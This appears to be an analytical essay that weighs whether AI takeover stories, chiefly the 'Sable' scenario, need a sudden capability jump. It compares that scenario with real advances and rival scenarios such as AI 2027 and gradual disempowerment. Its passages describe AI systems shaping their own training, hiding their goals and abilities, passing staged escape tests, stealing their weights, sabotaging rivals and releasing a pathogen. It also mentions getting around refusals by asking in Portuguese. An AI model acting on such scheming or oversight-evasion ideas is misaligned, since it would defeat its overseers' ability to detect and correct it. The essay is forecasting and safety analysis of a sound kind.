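A hundredfold increase in thinking raised o1's accuracy on a math contest from about 20 to 80 percent. A square-root law would increase Sable's thinking more than 400-fold overnight, which might be enough for the story. A fourth-root law probably would not be enough, unless Sable was already very strong on a single machine.

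The problem also has to split into parts that machines can work on at the same time. If 1 percent of the work consists of steps that must follow one another, no number of machines can speed up the work more than a hundredfold. For Sable to get even half the benefit of 200,000 machines, such steps could make up only about one part in 200,000 of the work. Searching for a proof may come fairly close to that limit, because machines can try different approaches simultaneously. Laboratory work or persuading people would be much harder to divide.

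### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI carried out a run not far from Sable's in scale. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down by developing a singularity. According to OpenAI's figures, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the proof took about 88 hours, and the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. If a token counts as a word, the book's method converts that to nearly 1,900 years of human thought, about a ninth of the thinking Sable does in its night.

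The costs are similar too. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Sable's run would use 3.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost $6 million to $13 million at $2 to $4 an hour.

A company can already put thousands of agents to work on one problem and get a result that human mathematicians had not reached. But this does not establish a parallel scaling law, because OpenAI also used a new internal model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Without comparison runs using 100 or 1,000 agents, nobody can tell how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the better model.

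### Would it arrive in one step?

The book's critics and defenders have argued about how suddenly such a law would appear. In *The title is reasonable*, a post defending the book on the forum LessWrong, Raemon (2025) wrote that Galvanic would first run Sable on less compute and then scale it up by a large multiple. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the story contains a bigger jump than current trends suggest.

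Raemon replied that smooth trends consist of many small lumps, and that some lumps could be large. Parallel scaling is the sort of thing a company might try and get to work, and Raemon considers it fairly comparable to the invention of chain of thought. A new architecture would have been closer to the transformer, but it would have seemed like magic to ordinary readers. Raemon added that once a new technique works at a small scale, companies tend to scale it up by at least a factor of two, often more. Sometimes the resulting gain will be more than their safeguards can handle.

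Greenblatt roughly agreed with much of this but expected developers to find a poor version of parallel scaling first. Even a version that worked only a little would be worth scaling up, and the company would have to tune and measure it as it did so. Greenblatt also found it odd that modest theorems impress Galvanic when Sable could comfortably prove the Riemann hypothesis. Such a gap would require either a large jump in capability or a series of AI systems that increasingly hid their abilities. Greenblatt told Raemon that a smoother path would substantially reduce the danger but not make the situation safe.

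Research so far has gone more as Greenblatt expected. Majority voting was a weak form of parallel scaling, and researchers have since measured many others. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a scaling law to the performance of one to eight AI research agents over 72 hours and finds diminishing returns. *EvoDuet* fits Chen and colleagues' law using up to four streams and predicts the loss with eight streams almost perfectly.

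But predicting one doubling is much easier than predicting the nearly 15 doublings from 8 machines to 200,000. The fourth-root law and the published law look almost the same at eight machines but differ by a factor of nearly four at 200,000. A trial on 1,000 machines, half a percent of Galvanic's cluster, would make the difference fairly clear. Even a company that scaled up tenfold at a time would get results at 80, 800, 8,000 and 80,000 machines before the full run.

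Those trials might take only a week, since the company already owns the machines. The company would then know a large gain was coming, but outsiders could still experience it as a jump. Greenblatt's argument is therefore stronger on whether Galvanic would be surprised than on whether outsiders would be.

Raemon's comparison with chain of thought is only partly right. Both discoveries use more compute for each answer, so both can spread quickly across existing hardware. But chain-of-thought prompting worked on models people already had, while Sable's ability comes from a new way of training. In that respect Sable is closer to reasoning models, whose first versions were about nine months ahead of the old trend.

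The Riemann hypothesis was also proved in stages. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove it but improved a related result about how many zeros of the zeta function obey it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported the proof of a weaker form in October. According to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof produced with Claude, and two organizations that work on Lean confirmed it the next day.

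The public could therefore see progress for more than three months before the full proof. In the book, Sable leaves the hypothesis unproved to avoid attention, so the public would have had no such notice.

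## What the cases share and where they differ

In the book, parallel scaling makes one system far stronger at almost everything overnight. No real discovery has done this. The table compares the five real cases with the imagined one. A discovery can cut the compute needed by a constant factor, improve the scaling exponent, or add a new input to scale.

| Case | Kind of discovery | Size of the gain | From first result to effect at the frontier | Did small experiments foretell it? | When rivals had it |
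|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | Better exponent | 9 times less compute in translation; perhaps 352 times at the compute levels of 2023 | About three years, to GPT-3 | Partly; its lead was modest at small scale | At once; Google published it |
| Pretraining scaling laws, 2020 and 2022 | Closest to a better exponent: a better split of compute, worth more at larger scale | 1.5 to 3.7 times less compute at 2023 levels, from the 2022 correction | Four months, to GPT-3 | Yes for loss, no for the best model size | At once, from the papers |
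| Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022 | New input: test-time compute | Over 8.6 times the training compute on one math test; little outside math, logic and symbolic tasks | None; it worked on existing models | No; small models got slightly worse | At once |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | New inputs: reinforcement learning and test-time compute | About nine months of progress on the ECI, then twice the old pace | Over a year | Apparently, inside OpenAI | DeepSeek within four months |
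| Faster fall in loss, 2026 | Unknown; perhaps a backlog of ordinary gains | Over five years of progress in loss at the old rate; no break in the ECI | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic's loss also fell faster, but less clearly |
| Parallel scaling (imagined) | New input: machines thinking together | Enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis | One 16-hour run | No | No time to copy it |

In the real cases, the broader gains took longer. Chain-of-thought prompting worked immediately but helped with a narrow range of tasks. Reasoning models improved a wider range, but OpenAI needed more than a year to build them, and the first step was modest. The transformer's gain was broad and eventually very large, but it built up over years. GPT-3 comes closest to being an exception, since it was a broad improvement that followed the scaling law by four months, but OpenAI needed far more compute to achieve it.

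Parallel scaling has something in common with each case. Like the transformer, it makes better use of chips that work side by side. Galvanic scales it up in one large step, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Like chain of thought, it uses machines the company already owns, and like reasoning models, it comes from a new way of training. Outsiders see nothing while it happens, as with the fall in loss in early 2026.

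Two features of the scaling-law route have no real precedent. It combines a large, general gain with an immediate one, and the developer learns the size of the gain only from the full training run. By contrast, OpenAI had a rough idea of GPT-3's loss in advance, and it had charts for o1 showing how accuracy rose with compute.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on large steps

Whether AI could produce such a combination is part of an older argument about how technology improves. In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated it at length in writing with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano had predicted in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

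Christiano argues that when something is valuable, many people try to build it, and they will build and use a poor version before anyone has a good one. He said that whatever a world-ending prototype could do, "there were earlier systems that could do practically the same thing". By this reasoning, if one AI could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, a system from years earlier could have done so in a month and would have reached that level first.

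Yudkowsky accepts that there are always predecessors but denies that their effects are proportional to how closely they resemble what follows. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started, the same pile of uranium and graphite fell just short of sustaining a chain reaction. The outcome depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At a factor of 0.999, a population of neutrons shrinks to about 0.005 percent of its size over 10,000 generations, and at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold. Chimpanzees are another example, with most of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world.

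Christiano replied that AI developers are selecting for usefulness, which evolution was not, so the usefulness of AI should rise fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows that a small change to a brain can make it far more general, whatever the change was for.

Much of the disagreement is about how thoroughly people search for improvements. Christiano expects large improvements for little investment mainly where few people have looked. On this view, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made a large jump because a big laboratory entered a field of individual programmers, and even that jump equalled only a few years of progress. He expects such openings to become rarer as spending on AI grows. Yudkowsky thinks advances often come from places where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". In 1903, the world spent a great deal on transport but very little on anything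 resembling the Wright brothers' aircraft.

Christiano doubted that adding the transformer to the scaling curves of the time would make them jump much, compared with simply making models larger. Yudkowsky replied that this would not count against the theory, because a decisive technology might start with no big gain on existing tasks and then scale much faster on some less popular one. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's lead was small at first and much larger with more compute, which partly supports both views.

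It was difficult to settle the matter with examples. Later in 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought it might refute Christiano's view outright, but he had trouble working out how many frames its predecessor, MuZero, would have needed, and the size of the jump can't be determined without that baseline.

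The real cases mostly support Christiano's claim that weak versions come first. People were prompting models to reason step by step more than two years before o1, and Baidu's researchers found power laws before OpenAI did. But Yudkowsky has a point that even a busy field can neglect some areas, since for about a year no one measured the effect of telling a model to split a problem into steps.

A record of smooth progress is also weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's theory than it looks, because the theory is about a threshold, and none of these discoveries clearly crossed the kind he has in mind. Christiano objected that if the theory predicts nothing unusual until the end, Yudkowsky cannot claim that AI's past surprises confirm it. That seems logically right to me, but it doesn't settle whether such a threshold exists.

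### Jumps in other technologies

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about how often technologies jump, which people can count. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, from building height to the temperature at which materials superconduct. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the record arrived. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new machine brings it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in only five years, so the jump is 95 years.

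They found ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead, and 53 that caused smaller or less certain jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
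- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- intercontinental missiles
- a ceramic superconductor found in 1987

About a third of the trends had at least one clear jump of this size, and on average such jumps made up 14 percent of a trend's total progress. But the chance of one in any given year was only about 0.1 percent per trend. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends it suspected of containing jumps.

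The study's two AI trends were chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and error rates around AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Neither had a jump of even ten years. But ten years in AI is equal to about a millionfold growth in compute, so the study would not have counted the nine-month step from reasoning models, or even a two-year jump, which could easily be enough for a takeover scenario. The image-recognition trend also had only two years of earlier data.

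The study's patterns apply to the AI cases better than its frequencies do. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but reasoning models fit it well, with a small step followed by faster progress. Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, than in other measures. Similarly, chain of thought had a larger effect on a math test than on everything else.

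Some of the largest jumps came from a technology that had been improving steadily before it could affect the record. Aircraft got faster every year after 1903, but they lacked the range to cross the Atlantic until 1919, when the record speed for crossing it rose about fourfold at once. Grace points out that an observer could have foreseen the similar jump from missiles by watching the speed of rockets. The equivalent in AI would be to track methods that are not yet useful at the frontier but are improving faster than the ones in use.

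### Many small gains or a few large ones

If progress in AI consists of many small improvements, one discovery is unlikely to put a company far ahead. The most detailed public record of such improvements is the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced the Muon optimizer. In *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's founder, Jordan, asks contestants to train a network to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 GPUs.

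METR (2026) reviewed all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, with the average record cutting the time by a little over 4 percent. METR also sorted the records by how original their ideas were. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a 21-fold speedup, while the deep ideas and the one breakthrough, Muon, added only about 1.5-fold. One contributor gained 30 percent mainly by switching to a newly released software library.

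Techniques that contributors took directly from papers or libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, those they adapted gave 3.0-fold, and those they invented in the contest gave 1.6-fold. Part of the early speedup therefore came from catching up with what leading researchers already knew.

Progress was uneven over time. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by a fifth. Automated search can also add small gains. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents worked on a version of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, the better agent needed 2,930 training steps, 2 percent fewer than the best human entry's 2,990.

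*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of Gundlach's team, spreads the speedrun's gains over the seven years since GPT-2 and estimates an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year. None of the innovations clearly became more valuable with scale, and some were probably tricks that work only at one size. But the contest could hardly have shown such an effect, because it fixes the model size and target loss and so doesn't reward a better scaling exponent. The record also omits failed ideas, which makes steady progress look easier than it was.

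The total cost of training a model like GPT-2 has fallen much further. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says it fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold drop. Cheaper computing accounts for roughly a factor of ten in that drop.

The speedrun also keeps the training text fixed, but better text may have mattered more than anything its contestants did. In Patel and Han's small-scale comparison, better data brought a 12.0-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, or about 1.5-fold a year, while better models brought a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24-fold a year. The two kinds of gain were largely independent, so a developer did not need the newest recipe to benefit from the newest data. In 2019 the standard public collection held about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the best collections drew on the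 whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. They think it contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, because it kept training stable and fit bigger models into memory. Measuring efficiency at small scale misses most of that contribution. Careful filtering of training text may also help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from mediocre text. The comparison also starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest known change in model design.

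Progress at a fixed small size looks like a long series of modest gains, but across many sizes one design accounts for most of it, if the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues is roughly right. A company would probably not pull far ahead by collecting speedrun-style improvements faster than its rivals, since most of them are small and many come from published work. It could pull far ahead by finding a design as important as the transformer and keeping it secret, but this would cause a jump only if the timing were also right.

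### When a discovery could still cause a jump

In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that the size of a discontinuity depends on whether people build the first version of something before or after the point when it would be a very big deal. Nuclear weapons were first built after that point. Grace notes that by the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, building one was already worth a huge effort. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT for their weight.

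A late discovery in AI could draw on a large existing stock of chips. How much more compute it could use right away depends on whether it applies to training or to answering questions. A company's largest training runs probably already use a good part of its hardware, so a new pretraining method could not immediately get a hundred times more compute, but a single answer uses almost none of that hardware. If a hard problem normally gets one GPU for an hour, the 3.2 million GPU-hours in Sable's night are 3.2 million times the usual amount.

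However, a company can do this for only a few problems at a time, and could not do it for millions of customers. If the same night of computing were split among a thousand problems, each would get 3,200 GPU-hours. So a discovery of this kind might produce an extraordinary result on one chosen problem but barely change benchmark scores, because benchmarks test models on many problems with ordinary amounts of compute.

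The gain would also arrive sooner if the method worked on existing models, as chain-of-thought prompting did. A new pretraining method produces a gain only after a training run of several months, during which the developer can watch the loss and rivals can make their own progress. DeepSeek-R1 was in between, since it needed extra training, but only a small fraction of what its base model had taken. A company with a large cluster could do that much training without much difficulty.

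Methods that work on existing models are the easiest for other people to find. Thousands of researchers and hobbyists can try a new prompt or a new way of combining answers, so a large gain that shows up on a few machines is unlikely to stay hidden for long. A gain that appeared only on a very large cluster could stay hidden, because few companies can use one for experiments. The most worrying candidate is therefore an addition to training that takes little extra compute and helps very little on ten machines but a great deal on 100,000. With published methods for parallel thinking, most of the benefit has so far come from the first few machines.

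## How much takeover scenarios depend on a sudden jump

A jump in capability can help an AI system take over in three ways. It can give the system such a lead that no comparable AI exists to compete with it or help expose it. It can carry the system past the range in which developers have tested their safety methods. It can also leave people without warning, because no weaker system has tried something similar, failed, and alarmed them while they could still act.

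These effects can occur separately. If three companies made the same jump in the same month, none of them would have a lead, but all three would be relying on untested safety methods. A company that improved its models steadily but in secret could take the public by surprise without any jump. Well-known takeover scenarios differ in which of these effects they depend on.

| Scenario | What drives progress | Lead over other AIs | Untested safety methods | Lost warning |
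|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, in the book | Parallel scaling, neuralese and long-term memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sable, in the video | A scaled-up language model | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| *AI 2027* | AI systems doing AI research | Yes | Yes | No; people see the danger and may carry on |
| Joshua Clymer's story | AI systems doing AI research | Yes | Yes | Mostly, because the AI hides its aims |
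| *What failure looks like* | Gradual spread of AI | No | Only in a crisis | No |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Gradual spread of AI | No | No | No |

### Sable with and without its jump

In the book, Galvanic trains Sable not to escape, using half a dozen methods that worked on earlier models. During the 16-hour run, Sable's thoughts about how to think build up until it reasons in concepts that one of Galvanic's alarms doesn't recognize. In passages quoted by AI in Context, Sable uses this freedom to influence its own training. It knows that Galvanic will train it further on its solutions, so it repeats the thoughts it wants to keep while it solves some of the problems. The training then strengthens those thoughts along with the math.

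Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, summarizes the rest of the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Galvanic releases only a weaker model, but Sable has found a way to shape that one too. The least closely watched copies find each other, steal the full model and run it on computers rented with stolen cryptocurrency. Sable sabotages rival companies and builds up factories and laboratories. It then releases a virus that seems like a mild cold but, a month later, causes an average of twelve cancers in each infected person. To find treatments, people give AI systems ever more computing power and control over the economy. Sable finally works out how to become far smarter without losing its goals, and humanity dies.

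The jump matters most on the first night. Afterwards Sable holds back from full self-improvement because it isn't sure a smarter version would share its goals. If Galvanic had reached the same level through a series of slightly stronger models, the alarm could still have failed, since safety training often fails to carry over even to small changes. Yudkowsky and Soares cite chatbots trained in English to refuse requests for drug recipes. In 2024, users found that asking in Portuguese helped get around the refusals. But with gradual progress, some earlier models would probably have made clumsy attempts to escape, and Galvanic would have had a chance to notice.

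Sable's sabotage of rivals would be less plausible without a lead, because the rivals' own AI systems would be about as good at finding intrusions as Sable was at hiding them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this would save anyone. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of their book, quotes them as saying they could have described thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for a day when turning on humanity would succeed. That version works without a single leader, but only if the AIs wait together and none would gain by informing on the rest.

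AI in Context's video removes the discovery from the story. Its version of Sable has no parallel scaling, neuralese or long-term memory. Instead, it reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly. AI in Context made these changes partly to keep the story simple and partly to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

The video's story still seems to depend on a jump. Its companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists sources on how realistic the story is. For a "single run that yielded huge progress", it cites o1's results on a puzzle benchmark. On the ECI, the full o1 was about 16 months ahead of the old trend, and a rival passed it in less than four months. A lead of that size might be enough to get past a safety test, but it would leave Sable little time to sabotage its competitors. Reasoning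 in words also makes the plot harder, because Sable's developers could read its plans if they looked.

### Fast research instead of a discovery

In *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems take over more and more of the research at a leading American company, and each generation helps build the next. No single discovery transforms a system overnight. In 2027 the automated researchers develop neuralese, which results from faster research and also leads to further progress.

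Inference Magazine's critical review, *AI 2027*, gives the dates and speedups behind the plot. The last column below assumes that each speedup holds until the next milestone.

| Milestone | Date | Speed of AI research | Progress before the next milestone, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 20 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 8 years |
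| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 104 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

Each step follows from the one before, but together they amount to more than a century of research in 13 months. A rise this steep has the same effects as a jump, even if it is continuous. It can also turn a small lead into a huge one. When research runs at 250 times the old pace, a company two months behind is missing about 42 years of research at the old pace.

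The scenario depends much less on people losing advance warning. The leading companies stop releasing their best models, so the public knows little until a whistleblower talks to the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and political figures then has to weigh the risk that the AI is misaligned against the risk of losing a race with China. In one ending, the committee pushes ahead and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and puts more work into alignment.

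Inference Magazine doubts the speedups, mainly because companies are short of computing power for experiments. It expects a superhuman coder to make research 1.2 to 3 times as fast. At those rates, the first 20 months of progress would take 7 to 17 months instead of four. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic had already doubled in speed by October 2026, which is within the range of 1.2 to 3 times.

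Without the extreme speedups, the committee would still face the same choice and could still choose badly. But it would have more time to study each model before the next one arrived, and a lead in the race would matter less. If research moved at three times the old pace, a two-month lead would amount to only six months of progress at the old pace.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tells a similar story in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025). An AI called U3 takes over much of the research at its company and improves quickly. Its developers can no longer follow its reasoning, and it behaves well in tests while hiding its goals. Copies of U3 escape the company's control, provoke a war between the United States and China, and release engineered pathogens.

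The story depends more on successful concealment than on the exact speed of research. If progress were slower, U3 would have to keep up its deception for longer, through more versions and inspections, which would make the plot less likely, but not impossible. A company that can't read its model's reasoning and trusts its good behavior could miss the problem for years.

### Takeover without a jump

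Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the fact that AI systems are easier to train toward goals people can measure than toward the ones they actually care about. A system might reduce reported crime without reducing crime, or raise a company's profits without making its customers better off. As such systems take over more decisions, people gradually lose the ability to steer society, even while the measurements look good.

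In the second part of Christiano's account, training also produces systems that seek influence, because seeking influence is often a good way to score well. These systems cooperate while it benefits them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster disrupts normal life, some of the systems stop cooperating, and failures spread faster than people can contain them. No single AI needs a lead over the others, but there is still an abrupt change, because a crisis can take AI systems outside the conditions in which people tested them, much as a jump in capability would.

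*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose control without an abrupt event, even if no AI ever planned to seize it. The paper argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work more cheaply, that dependence weakens, and so does ordinary people's power to protect their interests. A company or country that kept using people would risk falling behind those that switched to AI.

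A sudden jump would leave less time to adapt and so make this process harder to manage, but the argument doesn't depend on one. The argument's weak point is that a slow process gives voters and governments many chances to change course, so Kulveit and colleagues have to show why people would keep failing to use them. Competition is a plausible reason, though countries do sometimes agree to limit it.

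### The criticism of Sable's jump

Alexander's main objection to the Sable story is that parallel scaling "feels like a deus ex machina". In the more moderate picture, many competing AIs improve over several years, whereas in the Sable story parallel scaling suddenly takes one AI from safe to dangerous. Alexander argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a discovery is likely, it is their central disagreement with more moderate people and they should defend it at length. If they don't think so, it is unclear why they put it in the story.

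The original version of Clara Collier's *Asterisk* review, *More Was Possible*, argued that the book's whole argument depends on an intelligence explosion, and that the book hardly defends this idea. Collier also argued that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right.

After defenders of the book replied, Clara Collier withdrew the claim about an intelligence explosion but still held that the argument needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. Without such a jump, Collier finds the case for disaster plausible but far from certain. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim than that superintelligence would be risky. Alexander puts the chance of disaster below 25 percent and guesses that their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would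 put it at 95 to 99 percent.

In a short review, the philosopher William MacAskill also criticized the book's reliance on discontinuous progress. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90 percent confident that everything will go well, so a race to superintelligence has at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for a 10 percent risk and that he was criticizing a different view. He also denied thinking that everything will be fine as long as AI capabilities stay on trend.

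Some of the book's defenders deny that the story has a very unusual jump. One of them told Collier that Sable's abilities differ from those of earlier models only in degree. In the book, models had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024, and Sable is the first smart enough to succeed. The same defender compares Sable's three technical advances to the changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which included tool use, reinforcement learning on hard problems and much more AI-generated training data.

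The comparison is fair on the number of advances but weaker on timing. OpenAI released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including o1 and o3, so people could study most of these changes one at a time. Sable gets all its advances in one system, and nobody outside Galvanic sees it before the dangerous run. The defender concedes that the most likely course of events is somewhat smoother than the one in the book.

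### Whether a single threshold can replace the jump

*Contra Collier on IABIED* contends instead that the argument holds however fast AI capabilities improve. People will eventually build the first AI that could take over the world. If it is misaligned, it will do so, and nobody will get a second try. People can learn a lot from earlier systems, but an AI that tries to take over and fails was not capable of succeeding. The essay compares this to having one chance to deflect an asteroid, where experience with spacecraft helps but does not provide a second chance.

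This argument is right that there is a threshold nobody can safely rehearse crossing, but it doesn't follow that people will probably fail. The risk on that single attempt depends on how large the jump is. Suppose there are 20 equal steps from current systems to the first one that could take over, and each step has a 5 percent chance of breaking the safety methods. If a company jumps over all 20 steps at once, the chance that something has broken is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. If companies take one step at a time and repair every failure they find, only a failure at the last step is fatal, and the risk is 5 percent.

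Now suppose the companies go one step at a time but don't see the failures, because a misaligned system that is too weak to take over behaves well and waits. Each new model inherits the misalignment from the last one. The risk is then 64 percent, the same as with a sudden jump.

So the reply doesn't need a jump in capability if it adds a claim about behavior. *Contra Collier on IABIED* suggests one: the first dangerous AI may also be the first to put much effort into scheming, since an AI with no prospect of taking over has little reason to scheme. The essay treats this as uncertain and says there is only a single chance either way. That is true, but inferring from a single chance that we would very probably fail requires this assumption or a similar one.

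Companies might also see the failures, be unable to repair them, and continue anyway because of competition. The essay attributes roughly this view to Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is so hard that even a decade of smooth progress wouldn't be enough. This scenario doesn't require a sudden jump or concealment. But it depends on how hard alignment is and how recklessly companies behave, and a story about a single night provides little evidence about either.

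A misaligned model can hide its intentions more easily after a sudden jump in capability. When progress is gradual, some of the many models of middling ability will misjudge what they can get away with, and developers can look for them by staging fake chances to escape. If a misaligned model tries to escape in 1 percent of such tests, 300 tests have a 95 percent chance of catching it. If a sudden jump produces a model with much better judgment, that model may recognize the tests and pass them all, so more testing would hardly help.

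The defenders' argument is stronger for the systems that follow the first dangerous one. Each of these can also take over if its safety methods fail. If the methods have a 5 percent chance of failing on each system, the chance of at least one failure reaches 64 percent after 20 systems. The risk is lower if the methods improve or earlier AIs help check later ones. Gradual progress can greatly lower the risk from the first dangerous system without making the whole series safe.

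The level of intelligence an AI would need to take over may also change. Collier points out that whether it succeeds also depends on how people and other AIs respond. There may be a wide range in which AI systems are better than human experts but still can't defeat everyone. Biologists told Collier that engineering a disease like the one in the book would take many rounds of real experiments, which are slow however clever the planner is. If capable AI arrives gradually, people can also use it to strengthen their defenses before a more dangerous system appears.

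On the other hand, gradual progress may lead people to hand over so much control that a takeover becomes easier. Alexander expects something like this. He thinks Sable would mostly not need hacking or bioweapons, because companies will compete to put AI in charge of factories and much of the economy. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. A sudden jump would remove most of both effects, since it leaves little time to build defenses or give AI more control.

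### The Riemann hypothesis as a check

In the Sable story, Sable withholds a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to avoid attention. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge published an actual proof, made with Claude. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

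The real proof took much longer than a night. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Alpöge's timeline, which runs from an OpenAI result on October 6 to a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis on November 16. Alpöge also says he guided Claude toward the right approach before Claude got far ahead of him near the end. The model was not yet public, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), so Anthropic had the ability before outsiders could test it.

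But OpenAI was also at the frontier of AI mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes six months of major results before the proof, most of them from OpenAI. OpenAI's models settled a well-known geometry problem in May and the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and OpenAI released about 700 more results in October. Unlike Sable, Claude reached this level after a series of public advances, with a strong competitor near the same level.

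The proof also shows that an AI can reach this level in mathematics without taking over soon afterwards. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, calls it lucky that superhuman research arrived before AI systems could act with broad independence in the real world. Snider also thinks Claude has stayed trustworthy as it has grown more capable, which would let AI systems help with safety research. A commenter replied that this is good news only if alignment is a problem such research can solve.

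The proof is weaker evidence about whether AI systems hide their abilities. Snider notes that if Claude had said the hypothesis was too hard, Alpöge probably wouldn't have noticed anything wrong. So nobody can count the times a model has held back successfully. A scheming AI might also publish a proof, because useful models get more computing power and trust. If we think there is a 20 percent chance that a model is scheming, and that a scheming model would hide such a proof half the time, seeing the proof lowers the chance only to about 11 percent.

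The result also doesn't show how far this ability extends. Computers can check proofs, so training can improve mathematical ability faster than skills such as persuasion or long-term planning. Williams suggests that AI systems might solve the hardest math problems while still struggling to plan a wedding. Sable is superhuman at almost everything its plot requires, and a number theory proof doesn't test most of those skills.

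Yudkowsky is more worried. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance more often than any other mathematical result as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of 15 percent enriched uranium, which isn't weapons-grade but suggests the company may soon be able to make weapons-grade uranium. The concern is that the same methods could make AI very good at anything people can test, including AI research.

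According to Häggström, Soares makes a related point in reply to the suggestion that the hypothesis was easier than people had thought. If it was, Soares thinks it may be time to worry that much more efficient AI algorithms are also easier to find than expected. The concern is reasonable, but checking a new training method takes far more computing power than checking a proof, and models did poorly when tested directly on inventing new training methods.

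The forecasts made before the proof are evidence about how much protection a warning gives. In July, the central estimate for its date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s, and days before the proof it was 2035. A month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Forecasters had already seen AI systems solve one famous problem after another, so this surprise didn't come from a hidden jump. Within a week after the proof, the chance on a betting market that someone would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.
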